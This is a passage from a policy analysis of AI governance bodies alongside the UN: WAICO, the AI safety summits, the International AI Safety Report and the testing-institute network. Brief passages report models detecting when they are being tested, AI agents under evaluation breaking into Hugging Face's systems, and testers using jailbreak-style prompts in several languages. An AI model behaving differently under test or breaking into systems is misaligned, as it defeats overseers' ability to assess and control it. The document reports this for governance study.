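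The UN and the IAEA also promise the "fullest and promptest exchange" of appropriate information. Either may withhold material if sharing it would break the confidence of whoever supplied it, but the IAEA must still give the Security Council the information it requests for keeping or restoring peace. A body that tested AI models would face a similar problem, because it would hold companies' trade secrets and perhaps details of how to misuse their systems.

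The IAEA's agreement with the UN gives the UN much more information than control. If the Assembly or a UN council adopts a resolution about the IAEA, the IAEA must "consider" it and, on request, report what it did. The IAEA must also send its budget to the Assembly, which can comment only on the administrative side. It agrees to cooperate in measures the UN recommends to avoid duplication, and it must inform the UN before concluding a formal agreement with another intergovernmental organisation. That last duty could be useful in a field as crowded as AI, because the UN would learn of a new division of work before the parties had settled it. Both the Assembly and the IAEA's General Conference had to approve the agreement, and both must approve any amendment.

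### Registration and the priority of the Charter

Two other articles of the Charter apply whether or not an organisation has a tie to the UN. Article 102 requires UN members to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, a rule meant to discourage secret treaties. Registration doesn't imply that the UN approves of a treaty, but a party to an unregistered treaty can't invoke it before any UN organ, including the International Court of Justice.

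The Advisory Centre on WTO Law is a small organisation in Geneva that helps developing countries with trade disputes. According to the United Nations' *Agreement establishing the Advisory Centre on WTO Law* (1999), the founding treaty took effect in July 2001 and the Netherlands registered it in February 2005. Registration did not make the centre part of the UN. An AI summit's declaration is normally not a treaty, so the registration requirement in Article 102 of the UN Charter doesn't apply to it.

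Article 103 of the UN Charter looks more powerful, because it makes the Charter prevail when a state's obligations under it conflict with those under another international agreement. In 1992, Libya argued that an aviation treaty let it try two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing at home, but the Security Council had ordered it to surrender them. The International Court of Justice refused to issue an interim order protecting Libya's claimed rights, because the obligation to obey the Council appeared to take priority under Article 103.

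Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter obligations priority over conflicting obligations under other treaties, but non-binding bodies rarely create such conflicts. If the Global Dialogue's Co-Chairs favoured one method for testing AI models and an outside organisation recommended another, a government could lawfully follow either, both or neither. Article 103 would matter if the Security Council banned exports of AI chips to a country while a treaty required a state to supply them. It doesn't protect the UN from being replaced by an outside organisation, since the Charter doesn't oblige ministers to attend the Dialogue.

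### Which AI bodies can sign

An organisation has legal personality if it can hold rights and duties separately from its members. It can then, within its powers, sign treaties, own property, hire staff and bring legal claims. Founders often grant legal personality in the founding treaty. For example, the draft statute that UNCITRAL quotes gives the planned centre "full international legal personality". If the founders don't grant it, a court may infer it from the powers they gave the organisation, as the International Court of Justice did for the UN in 1949.

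WAICO, the intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai, is the best placed of the AI bodies outside the UN to sign a relationship agreement. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, notes that WAICO's founding agreement lists cooperation with other international organisations among its functions.

Observer status would be easier to get. WAICO appears to meet the 1994 criteria, it has many member states that could make the request, and the United States has no veto in the Assembly. The UN could also become an observer at WAICO. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), WAICO's Council may admit intergovernmental organisations as observers.

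A summit series or an informal network of testing institutes lacks legal personality, so it can't sign such an agreement. One institute may sign a memorandum for itself, but it can't commit the others. A summit series therefore has to approach the UN through its members, usually the host government, which can ask the Secretary-General to circulate the summit's declaration as a UN document, brief other delegations or propose a resolution. The Kimberley Process has done this routinely, but it has a chair every year and a scheme to report on. A summit declaration comes to the UN as one government's initiative, and the next host may not care about it.

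Organisations also rely on their hosts, at least at first. *Ambassador Lagumdžija at the UN* (Mission of Bosnia and Herzegovina to the UN, 2026) describes a briefing at UN headquarters on the Shanghai conference and the founding of WAICO. At the briefing, China's ambassador presented his country's approach.

### What resolution 79/325 offers

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, which created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, names none of the outside AI bodies. They can join the Dialogue as "relevant stakeholders", and the Panel may informally consult their experts. The Co-Chairs of the 2027 session must take stakeholders' contributions into account when seeking common understandings among governments. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reports that, before the Geneva session, the Co-Chairs invited stakeholders to volunteer as co-chairs of thematic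 discussions.

An intergovernmental organisation therefore gets roughly the same access as a company or university, and it does not have to report to the UN. Magliveras asks whether the UN could involve WAICO in the Dialogue separately from its member states. The resolution would allow this but does not give WAICO its own seat.

Bodies inside the UN system have a clearer role. The Assembly encouraged the specialised agencies and related organisations to consider the work of the Panel and the Dialogue when they help countries build AI capacity. More than 50 UN entities also exchange information through an inter-agency working group on AI, according to ITU. If WAICO signed a relationship agreement with the UN, the Assembly's encouragement would presumably extend to it. That could matter because WAICO and the UN both want to offer developing countries training and access to technology.

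### Whether formal ties change anything

One objection is that these ties produce only the appearance of coordination, with officials attending each other's meetings while both organisations carry on as before. The World Bank's lending in the 1960s is good evidence for this. In December 1965 the General Assembly asked the UN's specialised agencies to withhold assistance from Portugal because of its colonial rule, and from South Africa because of its racial policies. The Bank, a specialised agency, approved loans to both in 1966. It maintained that its founding treaty barred it from considering political factors, and the UN had no legal means of stopping it.

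Resolutions on cooperation can mean even less in practice. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the Assembly, at the meeting where it created the AI panel, also adopted a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Only the United States voted against it. Such a vote shows diplomatic support, but it is not evidence that the two organisations' staff will work together.

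The IAEA's record is stronger. In February 2006 its board voted to report Iran to the Security Council over its nuclear programme, and in December the Council imposed binding sanctions. The relationship agreement only partly explains this, because the IAEA's own statute also provides for such reports. Iran was also bound by a safeguards agreement that it could be reported for breaking. A report doesn't guarantee a strong response. When the IAEA reported North Korea in 1993, the Council only called on it to comply, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

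Legal ties have also supported practical work. In 2013 the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons set up a joint mission to eliminate Syria's declared chemical weapons programme. The organisation supplied the technical expertise, and the UN provided much of the logistics and security. *Treaties concerning the legal status of the United Nations*, a chapter of the UN's legal yearbook, includes the two bodies' agreement with Syria on the mission's status.

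The WTO has a loose tie to the UN as a whole, but it also has a narrower agreement with WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The *Agreement Between the World Intellectual Property Organization and the World Trade Organization* (1995) covers countries' laws and regulations, one provision of an older patent and trademark treaty, and technical assistance.

The objection therefore holds for general promises to cooperate, but is weaker against agreements that assign a task or send a particular kind of case to a body with power to act. For AI, this second kind of agreement would have few existing powers to draw on. WAICO could send the Assembly an annual report, but its listed functions do not include inspections, and the UN's AI bodies have no emergency powers. An agreement on capacity-building looks more useful. For instance, the UN and WAICO could share a list of training and computing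 projects and agree on who helps which country.

Timing is a further difficulty. UNCITRAL warns that making a relationship agreement is a "lengthy process" because both the organisation's governing body and the Assembly have to decide. The law of the sea tribunal signed its agreement fairly quickly, in December 1997, a little over a year after it opened, and applied it provisionally until the Assembly approved it the following September. The International Organization for Migration, founded in 1951, took 65 years to get an agreement. According to SESEC, WAICO was still settling its leadership in August 2026, so the Assembly may well decide the future of the Panel and the Dialogue before WAICO has a formal agreement with the UN.

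## The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai

WAICO resembles the UN more than any other body in the three AI cases. It has a founding treaty, any state can apply to join, and it promises developing countries the training and technology that their governments want most. It therefore has the best chance of drawing those governments away from the Global Dialogue. In November 2026, however, its signatories were still drafting its internal rules, and it was unclear whether the treaty had taken effect.

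### From a speech to 38 signatures

In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles that stressed national sovereignty and the interests of developing countries. It also supported talks within the UN framework on creating an international institution for AI, but China later created one outside the UN.

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference, three days after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. Alongside the proposal, China released its thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, in which it called the UN the "main channel" and supported the scientific panel and the dialogue that the General Assembly created a month later. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, list the plan's principles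 as benefit to the people, respect for sovereignty, development, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation.

China spent the next year gathering support. Xi took the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea on 1 November 2025, and by June 2026 China was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Russian news agency Interfax reports that President Putin backed the proposal in talks with Xi in February 2026.

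Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reports that the signatories included 10 African and 12 Asian states, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. No country had formally announced its membership before that day.

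Eight more states signed at the end of July: Dominica, Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam, according to EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported a total of 38 by 3 November. China calls all 38 "founding members", but a state that has only signed a treaty of this kind has not yet agreed to be bound by it.

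### Is the agreement in force?

According to Magliveras, the agreement takes effect under Article 15 after only three ratifications. The Standing Committee of China's legislature gave the first on 6 November in a one-sentence decision. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China had been the first to ratify, according to Xinhua.

Russia followed in mid-November, when Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement. The Russian broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November that the foreign ministry still had to notify China, which keeps the official record of who has joined. A decision at home does not normally bind a state internationally until the state formally notifies the other parties.

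Klerk.ru, a Russian website for accountants, reports that the agreement enters into force on 26 November 2026. But it gives the same date for Russia's decree, No. 1532, so it may have confused the two. The date can be right only if Russia and a third state both notified China within twenty days of China's ratification. That is possible, but none of these announcements names a third state, and China had good reason to publicise one. So the agreement may be in force, but this single report is weak evidence that it is.

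The signatories went ahead with preparations anyway, meeting in Beijing in November for what Iranian media called WAICO's first summit. Iran's state broadcaster described four working sessions on draft rules for the Council, the Secretariat and the finances. None of the drafts was final. Emadoddin Fatemizadeh, the head of Iran's AI development office, hoped the Council would hold its first formal session the following month.

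### Purposes, functions and the UN clause

Magliveras sets out the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: making human-centred AI available to everyone, creating a fair environment for international cooperation, narrowing the gap in access between countries, and addressing AI's risks together. Article 3 confines it to civilian AI and lists six functions:

- running a platform that matches supply and demand among members;
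- cooperating on capacity-building;
- aligning development strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- cooperating on research and open-source AI;
- promoting global AI governance "as well as convergence with the process within the U.N. framework";
- cooperating with other international organisations.

The convergence clause is the closest WAICO's founders came to making "we supplement the UN" a legal commitment, but the commitment is weak. WAICO's members could satisfy it either by adjusting their plans to the Global Dialogue's conclusions or by agreeing on a position in Shanghai and trying to persuade the Dialogue's participants to accept it. The clause doesn't require WAICO to send reports to the UN or consult it before acting, as the 1957 relationship agreement requires of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

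The civilian limit came under pressure almost immediately, when an Iranian diplomat at the Beijing meeting condemned the use of AI by the United States and Israel in their war against Iran and called for action against military AI, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. The speech alone does not widen WAICO's mandate, but if other members take up the subject, WAICO would enter an area that the Assembly deliberately excluded from the work of its own AI bodies.

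### Can the Council bind its members?

WAICO has only two organs, a Secretariat and a Council on which all members sit. The Council makes the decisions, elects a chairperson and may set up subsidiary bodies. WAICO has no scientific committee, inspectorate or court. At the Beijing meeting, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, and some other members welcomed the idea.

Magliveras thinks that WAICO could produce hard law, in the form of "legally binding principles and guidelines", without another treaty. He puts this conditionally, and the functions he lists don't support it well, because aligning, coordinating, promoting and encouraging don't involve commanding anyone. An organisation has only the powers that its members gave it, expressly or by implication, and it would be a stretch to infer a power to regulate national AI policy from the task of sharing good practice. China would be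 unlikely to champion such a power, because it has made sovereignty a central principle of its AI diplomacy.

The Council can impose obligations on internal matters. It sets each member's annual contribution, and a state that withdraws must give at least a year's notice and still pay what it owes. On how members govern AI, however, WAICO looks like a non-binding body founded by a treaty, at least until its Council tries to make binding decisions on the subject.

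### Counting the votes

The Council must first make "every effort" to reach consensus. If that fails, a draft passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided at least two-thirds of all members are present. The table shows how many votes in favour a decision needs if everyone present votes.

| Members of WAICO | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if everyone attends |
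|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras arrives at lower numbers. With 29 members he gives 13 votes, but two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so a draft with 13 votes would fail. He also warns that if only three states had ratified, a single vote could carry a decision. Because two members who both vote must agree, this could happen only if two members attended, one abstained, and WAICO followed the UN General Assembly's practice of not counting abstentions.

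His broader worry still holds. Three states could start an organisation with "World" in its name and adopt its budget, financial rules and rules of procedure before the other signatories had finished ratifying. States that ratified later would join a body whose practices were already set.

The rules he describes give China no veto. In a full session of 38 members, China would need 12 allies to reach the 13 votes that block a proposal. Even in an organisation of three, the other two members could outvote it. China's influence comes instead from hosting the headquarters and keeping the treaty records. Its planning agency and foreign ministry also convened the first working meeting with the signatories on 17 July, according to Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开* (2026).

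Funding could become another source of influence. Under Article 9, members pay on a scale based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency that has ten classes plus one for the least developed countries. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and may earn revenue from cooperative projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organisation's purposes. That safeguard will matter if AI companies offer to fund WAICO, because it helps to align technical standards and those companies would sell products built to them.

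### What WAICO has started to do

WAICO had not visibly begun any of the six risk-management tasks by the end of November 2026. Its signatories had spent their time setting it up. On 3 November a Chinese planning official said China was still working to make the organisation operational, according to Yicai.

WAICO is most likely to work on capacity-building. Guo said that it would concentrate on this and on practical cooperation for the Global South, broadly the developing countries. Standards are the next most likely task. The planning official spoke of aligning strategies, governance rules and technical standards, which would bring WAICO close to the work of the International Telecommunication Union. Addressing risks is one of WAICO's purposes, but its listed functions do not include assessing risks, testing models, collecting reports or responding to emergencies. It also has no scientific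 body that could duplicate the UN's Scientific Panel.

"Managing AI risk" therefore overstates what WAICO plans to do. Its supply-and-demand platform sounds more like trade promotion. A health ministry might use it to find a company that sells software for reading X-rays, and in many cases that company would be Chinese. Other members also see commercial opportunities. Russian deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko told Interfax that taking part would help promote Russian technology in foreign markets. The United States has the same plan for American technology, so it has little ground to object.

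WAICO could replace the UN most readily in capacity-building, because governments can easily switch providers of training and computing power. But the need is large enough that a second provider could instead help more people. The outcome depends partly on how much WAICO can offer, and China has not yet published the organisation's budget.

### Fifteen bodies on two axes

In June 2026, a month before the signing, Guey and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro tried to work out how WAICO compares with its rivals. They coded public documents for fifteen AI instruments and institutions, from the EU's AI Act to the UN's new bodies, recording who may join each one, how much formal structure it has, and what it emphasises.

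For emphasis they scored principles at 0, 0.5 or 1 and combined five of them into an index:

*orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)*

A positive score means that a body leans towards sovereignty and development, and a negative score that it leans towards rights and safety. They placed breadth of membership on a scale from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a universal body. Formal machinery got one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. Ten of the fifteen show the pattern:

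| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Breadth | Formal machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| African Union strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
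| Network of AI safety institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues judge that only WAICO and the Chinese initiative that preceded it combine universal membership with a clear lean towards sovereignty and development. They conclude that WAICO would fill a position no established institution holds, and that a second centre of AI governance is forming around it.

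The coding shows a real difference in emphasis. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies in the sample got the top score for closing the development gap, while six of the other seven did. But the claim of an empty position is less robust. The index adds three principles and subtracts two, so a document that gave full weight to all five would score +1, not 0. UNESCO's recommendation, which also has universal membership and the top score for development, scores +1 too. It is only half a point from China's 2023 initiative, and changing the score for one principle by a single step could close that gap.

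Guey and colleagues acknowledge that other readers might score the cases differently, and they had not yet tested whether independent coders would agree. They also compared WAICO's stated intentions with the negotiated texts of older bodies, and founding statements tend to be broader and friendlier than what organisations later do. Part of the comparison is out of date because the signed agreement gives WAICO a charter and voting rules it lacked in June.

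### Three predictions and the list of signatories

The team also made three predictions about WAICO, which can be checked now that the signing has taken place. Xinhua, Reuters, Magliveras, EIN Presswire and News.ru's *Россия и Китай вместе с 25 странами создали всемирный альянс по ИИ* together name 24 of the 38 signatories, which is enough for a rough test.

They predicted that members would mostly be developing countries absent from Western-led bodies. The prediction has held up well. About two-thirds of the 24 members, including Laos, Togo, Tanzania and Uzbekistan, took part in none of the seven AI initiatives that the UN's Advisory Body counted in 2024. The exceptions include some of the largest members, such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa.

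They also expected that WAICO would impose no political or values-based condition on members. This is formally correct, because Article 10 opens membership to all states and names no criteria. However, the Council must approve each application and can reject a state without recording its reasons, so nobody will know how open the organisation is until a state its members dislike tries to join.

The third prediction was that WAICO would share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded in 2020 around human rights and democratic values. Two of the 24 countries, Brazil and Serbia, belong to both. The Partnership had 28 member countries, besides the EU, before it merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024, so a random draw of 24 UN members would include three or four of them on average. The overlap is therefore only slightly smaller than chance would produce, and the 14 unnamed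 signatories could change the result.

There is even less sign of separation between WAICO and the network of AI safety institutes. Kenya has joined both. The network began with nine countries and the EU, so 24 states chosen at random would include, on average, about one of its members.

All three predictions have more or less come true, but they were fairly safe and can't settle whether WAICO helps or harms the UN. An organisation like this would attract developing countries and impose no political test whether it filled a gap the UN had left or was meant to compete with the UN for their loyalty. The countries named so far cast some doubt on the picture of two opposing camps. Brazil, Serbia and Kenya evidently saw no need to choose, and neither did Kazakhstan over Pax Silica.

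### Complement, rival or caucus

Chinese officials present WAICO as a complement to the UN. On 17 July a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian how the organisation related to the UN's AI platforms. Lin replied that China had always favoured governing AI within the UN framework, and mentioned China's support for the Global Digital Compact and for an Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, according to Xinhua. He did not explain how WAICO and the UN platforms would divide their work.

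Guterres seemed to endorse the project. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and saying that every nation needs a seat at the table. His presence at the signing was valuable to China and makes it harder to describe WAICO as an attack on the UN. But the Secretary-General cannot commit the General Assembly, and many of its member states have not signed the agreement. Calling WAICO a "natural development" also does not settle how it and the UN should divide their work.

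Critics see the organization as a rival. La Verità ran the headline *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* ("China wants to dictate the rules of artificial intelligence. Europe falls behind"). Magliveras criticizes the UN more than China. He thinks the UN should have regulated AI globally, and that newcomers will naturally try to "usurp" that role while the UN is lost in meaningless discussions. Not all Western opinion is hostile, though. A 2025 editorial in *Nature* argued that other countries should engage with China's efforts on AI governance.

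These critics are more convincing about China's ambitions than about WAICO's ability to fulfil them. China wants influence over AI rules, as the United States does, and it made diplomatic sacrifices to bring in 37 other governments. But an organisation with no final rules of procedure, no known budget and perhaps no treaty in force cannot yet dictate anything. If it currently rivals anyone, it is the Western clubs, which have mostly treated development as secondary. Guey and colleagues interpret it partly this way, as a case of competitive regime creation.

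They find another reading more persuasive, in which developing countries use WAICO to agree on positions before taking them to larger forums. They call it "a caucus with an address". Magliveras cites a similar suggestion by Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, that China will use WAICO's work to influence discussions at the UN. The Russian foreign ministry comes close to describing this plan. It wants WAICO to treat the UN as the central forum on AI and to assist the negotiations there, according to the Russian news site Rambler.

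Reading WAICO as a caucus fits both its membership and the convergence clause, and a caucus is not necessarily bad for the UN. The Group of 77 has coordinated the positions of developing countries at the UN since 1964, and it needs the UN to remain important because its coordination would otherwise have no purpose. If WAICO prepared its members better for meetings in New York, it could make the Global Dialogue more useful to small delegations that now arrive with little to say on a technical subject.

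Unlike the Group of 77, however, WAICO would hand out projects and align technical standards. A government that depended on WAICO for its AI training might hesitate to depart from the common position at the UN. If members settled their views in Shanghai and refused to reopen them, the Dialogue would be less useful even with full attendance. China can win support at the UN without WAICO, as it did in 2024 when the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on capacity-building by consensus.

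The Global Dialogue's New York session in May 2027 will be the first good opportunity to see the difference. WAICO's members might arrive with a joint draft and bargain over it with everyone else. Or they might send junior officials there and keep their ministers for the Council's annual session.

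## AI safety summits, safety institutes and the G7 reporting scheme

The mostly Western-led arrangements have no founding treaty, yet they have produced more than WAICO, which has a treaty and many signatories but little work to show so far. Since 2023 they have produced two long scientific reports, commissioned by a series of AI summits; three joint exercises in testing AI models, run by a network of government institutes; and a public collection of company disclosures, requested by the G7.

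### Four summits and who signed

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight governments, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the dangers of the most advanced ("frontier") AI. An early criticism, in PoliticsHome's *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, was that the declaration neglected harms people were already suffering. Quartz lists two practical results: agreements to vet companies' models before release and to convene an expert panel inspired by the UN's climate panel.

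Summits followed in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). The series has no secretariat, so each host chooses the subject. It has shifted from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi, with much more attention to access and development.

| Summit | Text | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Declaration on frontier risks | Signed | Signed | Signed |
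| Seoul, 2024 | Ministers' statement on safety, innovation and inclusion | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Declined | Declined | Signed |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Declaration on AI's impact | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for different reasons. In his speech at the summit, US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

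The Paris statement, which the United States would not sign, also came closer to deferring to the UN than any other summit text. Its signatories, about 60 countries, reaffirmed that they would set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and promised to avoid duplicating existing work.

A year later the United States did endorse the New Delhi declaration, along with nearly 90 countries and organisations. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios repeated his government's rejection of global governance of AI. The two positions were compatible because the declaration was voluntary and required nothing of the governments that endorsed it.

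### Two scientific reports on AI

The expert panel promised at Bletchley became the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out five months before the UN Panel's first report. Like the UN Panel, the group behind the report reviews existing research for governments and makes no policy recommendations. It is therefore the outside body most likely to be duplicating the UN's work on AI.

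| | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
| Authors | Over 30 writers led by one Chair, with guidance from over 100 experts | 40 Panel members |
| Role of governments | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an adviser | The Assembly appointed the members |
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks in seven domains |
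| Secretariat | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal | The UN's technology office |
| Main audience | The New Delhi summit | The Global Dialogue in Geneva |

Four members of the Panel also worked on the Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, and Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf are among the Safety Report's 92 listed authors. So is Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the Panel's secretariat. A looser connection is through Liming Zhu of the national research agency CSIRO, who was Australia's nominee to the Safety Report according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Zhu has written about human oversight of AI with Panel member Qinghua Lu.

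The two projects share only four members out of 40, but one of the four leads both, and the second Safety Report shows signs of deliberate coordination. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues dropped those subjects to concentrate on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They explain that uncertainty is greatest there and that a narrower report would complement the UN Panel's. The outside group made a real concession by giving up work it was already doing, which few bodies that call themselves supplementary have done.

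The UN Panel covered a wider range of subjects, including farming, schools, labour markets, elections and the poor performance of AI in most languages. It cites a translation system for Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A report on frontier risks would probably leave this out, though health ministries in the region need to know about such failures.

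The reports still overlap on advanced AI. Both describe the "evidence dilemma" of acting too early or too late, and both warn that models can detect when they are being tested. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the Safety Report for the dilemma and updates some of its findings. In February, the Safety Report put the number of people using leading AI systems every week at at least 700 million, and by July the Panel's figure was over a billion.

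The overlap grew in September, when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief covers an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Panel, the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel concluded that stopping this one incident gives no assurance that humans can reliably control AI agents.

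Loss of control is also a central subject of the Safety Report and has its own chapter. The report's team also publishes short papers between editions, such as the one announced in AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, so both groups can respond to the same incident within weeks.

I would call this a division of labour with some duplication at the frontier, which has done little harm so far. Two independent reviews take few resources compared with what is at stake in the decisions they inform, and a finding is more persuasive if both reach it. The danger is that they come to disagree, which would let each government cite whichever assessment suits it. Bengio's double role makes that less likely, but the arrangement depends on him personally, and Panel members serve only three years.

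The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could also replace the Safety Report. The Panel will publish its next annual report for the Dialogue's session in May 2027, so it has a fixed audience of governments. The Safety Report depends on a series of summits that have increasingly focused less on safety. It also lacks official American support, because the United States is not among the 29 countries that nominated an adviser. If the summits stopped using the Safety Report, the Panel could take over its subject fairly easily.

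### Did the companies keep their promises?

AI companies made promises at the summits too. At Bletchley, leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. Compliance was patchy at first, but by the end of 2024 the British and American institutes had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

The arrangement still depends on the company's consent, because the British institute cannot use a voluntary promise to compel access. In September 2026, a Reuters article in The Business Times, *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*, cited reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

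The Seoul pledges were more detailed. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable and to explain how they would stay below it. They also pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They were to publish these plans before the Paris summit.

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated such plans, according to Bengio and colleagues. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, also counted 12 companies with plans, all of them among the 20 signatories of the Seoul pledges. So about 60 per cent of the signatories kept the pledge that was easiest to check, publishing a plan, though some did so late. xAI, for example, had only a draft ready for the Paris summit.

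It is harder to establish whether the companies follow their plans. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety document about it until several weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians then accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge, which Google denied. But the UN Panel reports that leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds. The Seoul pledges called for roughly this, though each company sets its own threshold and can change it.

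No summit has officially checked the promises made at an earlier one. In New Delhi, companies instead made new promises to share statistics about how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These are useful, but much less demanding than a promise not to deploy a dangerous model.

### The network of testing institutes

Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test AI models around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other countries followed. In November 2024 they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its British member, the AI Security Institute, lists ten participants: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

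The network has run three joint exercises, mainly to find out whether institutes in different countries could run the same test and trust each other's results. None led to a verdict on whether a model was safe to release.

American, British and Singaporean experts led the first joint test, which they presented when the network launched. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on several languages and on whether it stuck to the facts in a text it was given. Small differences in method could noticeably change a model's score. This is a serious problem for international testing, because two governments could examine the same model in good faith and disagree about its abilities.

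Singapore led the second exercise, timed for the Paris summit in February 2025. It covered ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. They gave the prompts to two models, one from Mistral and one from Google, then had another AI model grade the answers and asked people to check the grading.

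The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. The AI grader and the human reviewers also disagreed more in some cases than in others, so an institute that relied on automatic grading could overrate a model's safety in some languages. The UN Panel, which worries about languages that AI companies neglect, could use this kind of evidence. But the sample included only ten languages, and Tigrinya wasn't one of them. A country outside the network has no right to ask for its language to be included.

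The third exercise, whose results were published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. Because testing agents was so new, the institutes concentrated on method and drew few conclusions about the models. One lesson was that testers need to read the full record of what an agent did to tell whether it failed at a harmful task because it refused, which is reassuring, or just because it got confused.

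The published accounts of the second and third exercises list every member as a participant except the United States, which had helped lead the first. The Trump administration took office between the first exercise and the later two. In June 2025, it renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name.

The network made a similar change in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025). The British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents this as a renewed focus on the science of evaluation and announces that Britain will coordinate the network.

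The American institute remained a member and hosted the San Diego meeting that confirmed the change. NIST, the US standards agency it belongs to, says that members reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations that reflects many of the institute's efforts, including its draft guidance. NIST links this work to American policy, which favours international approaches that promote innovation and "reflect American values". The members later met in Seoul and continued to develop their guidance, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

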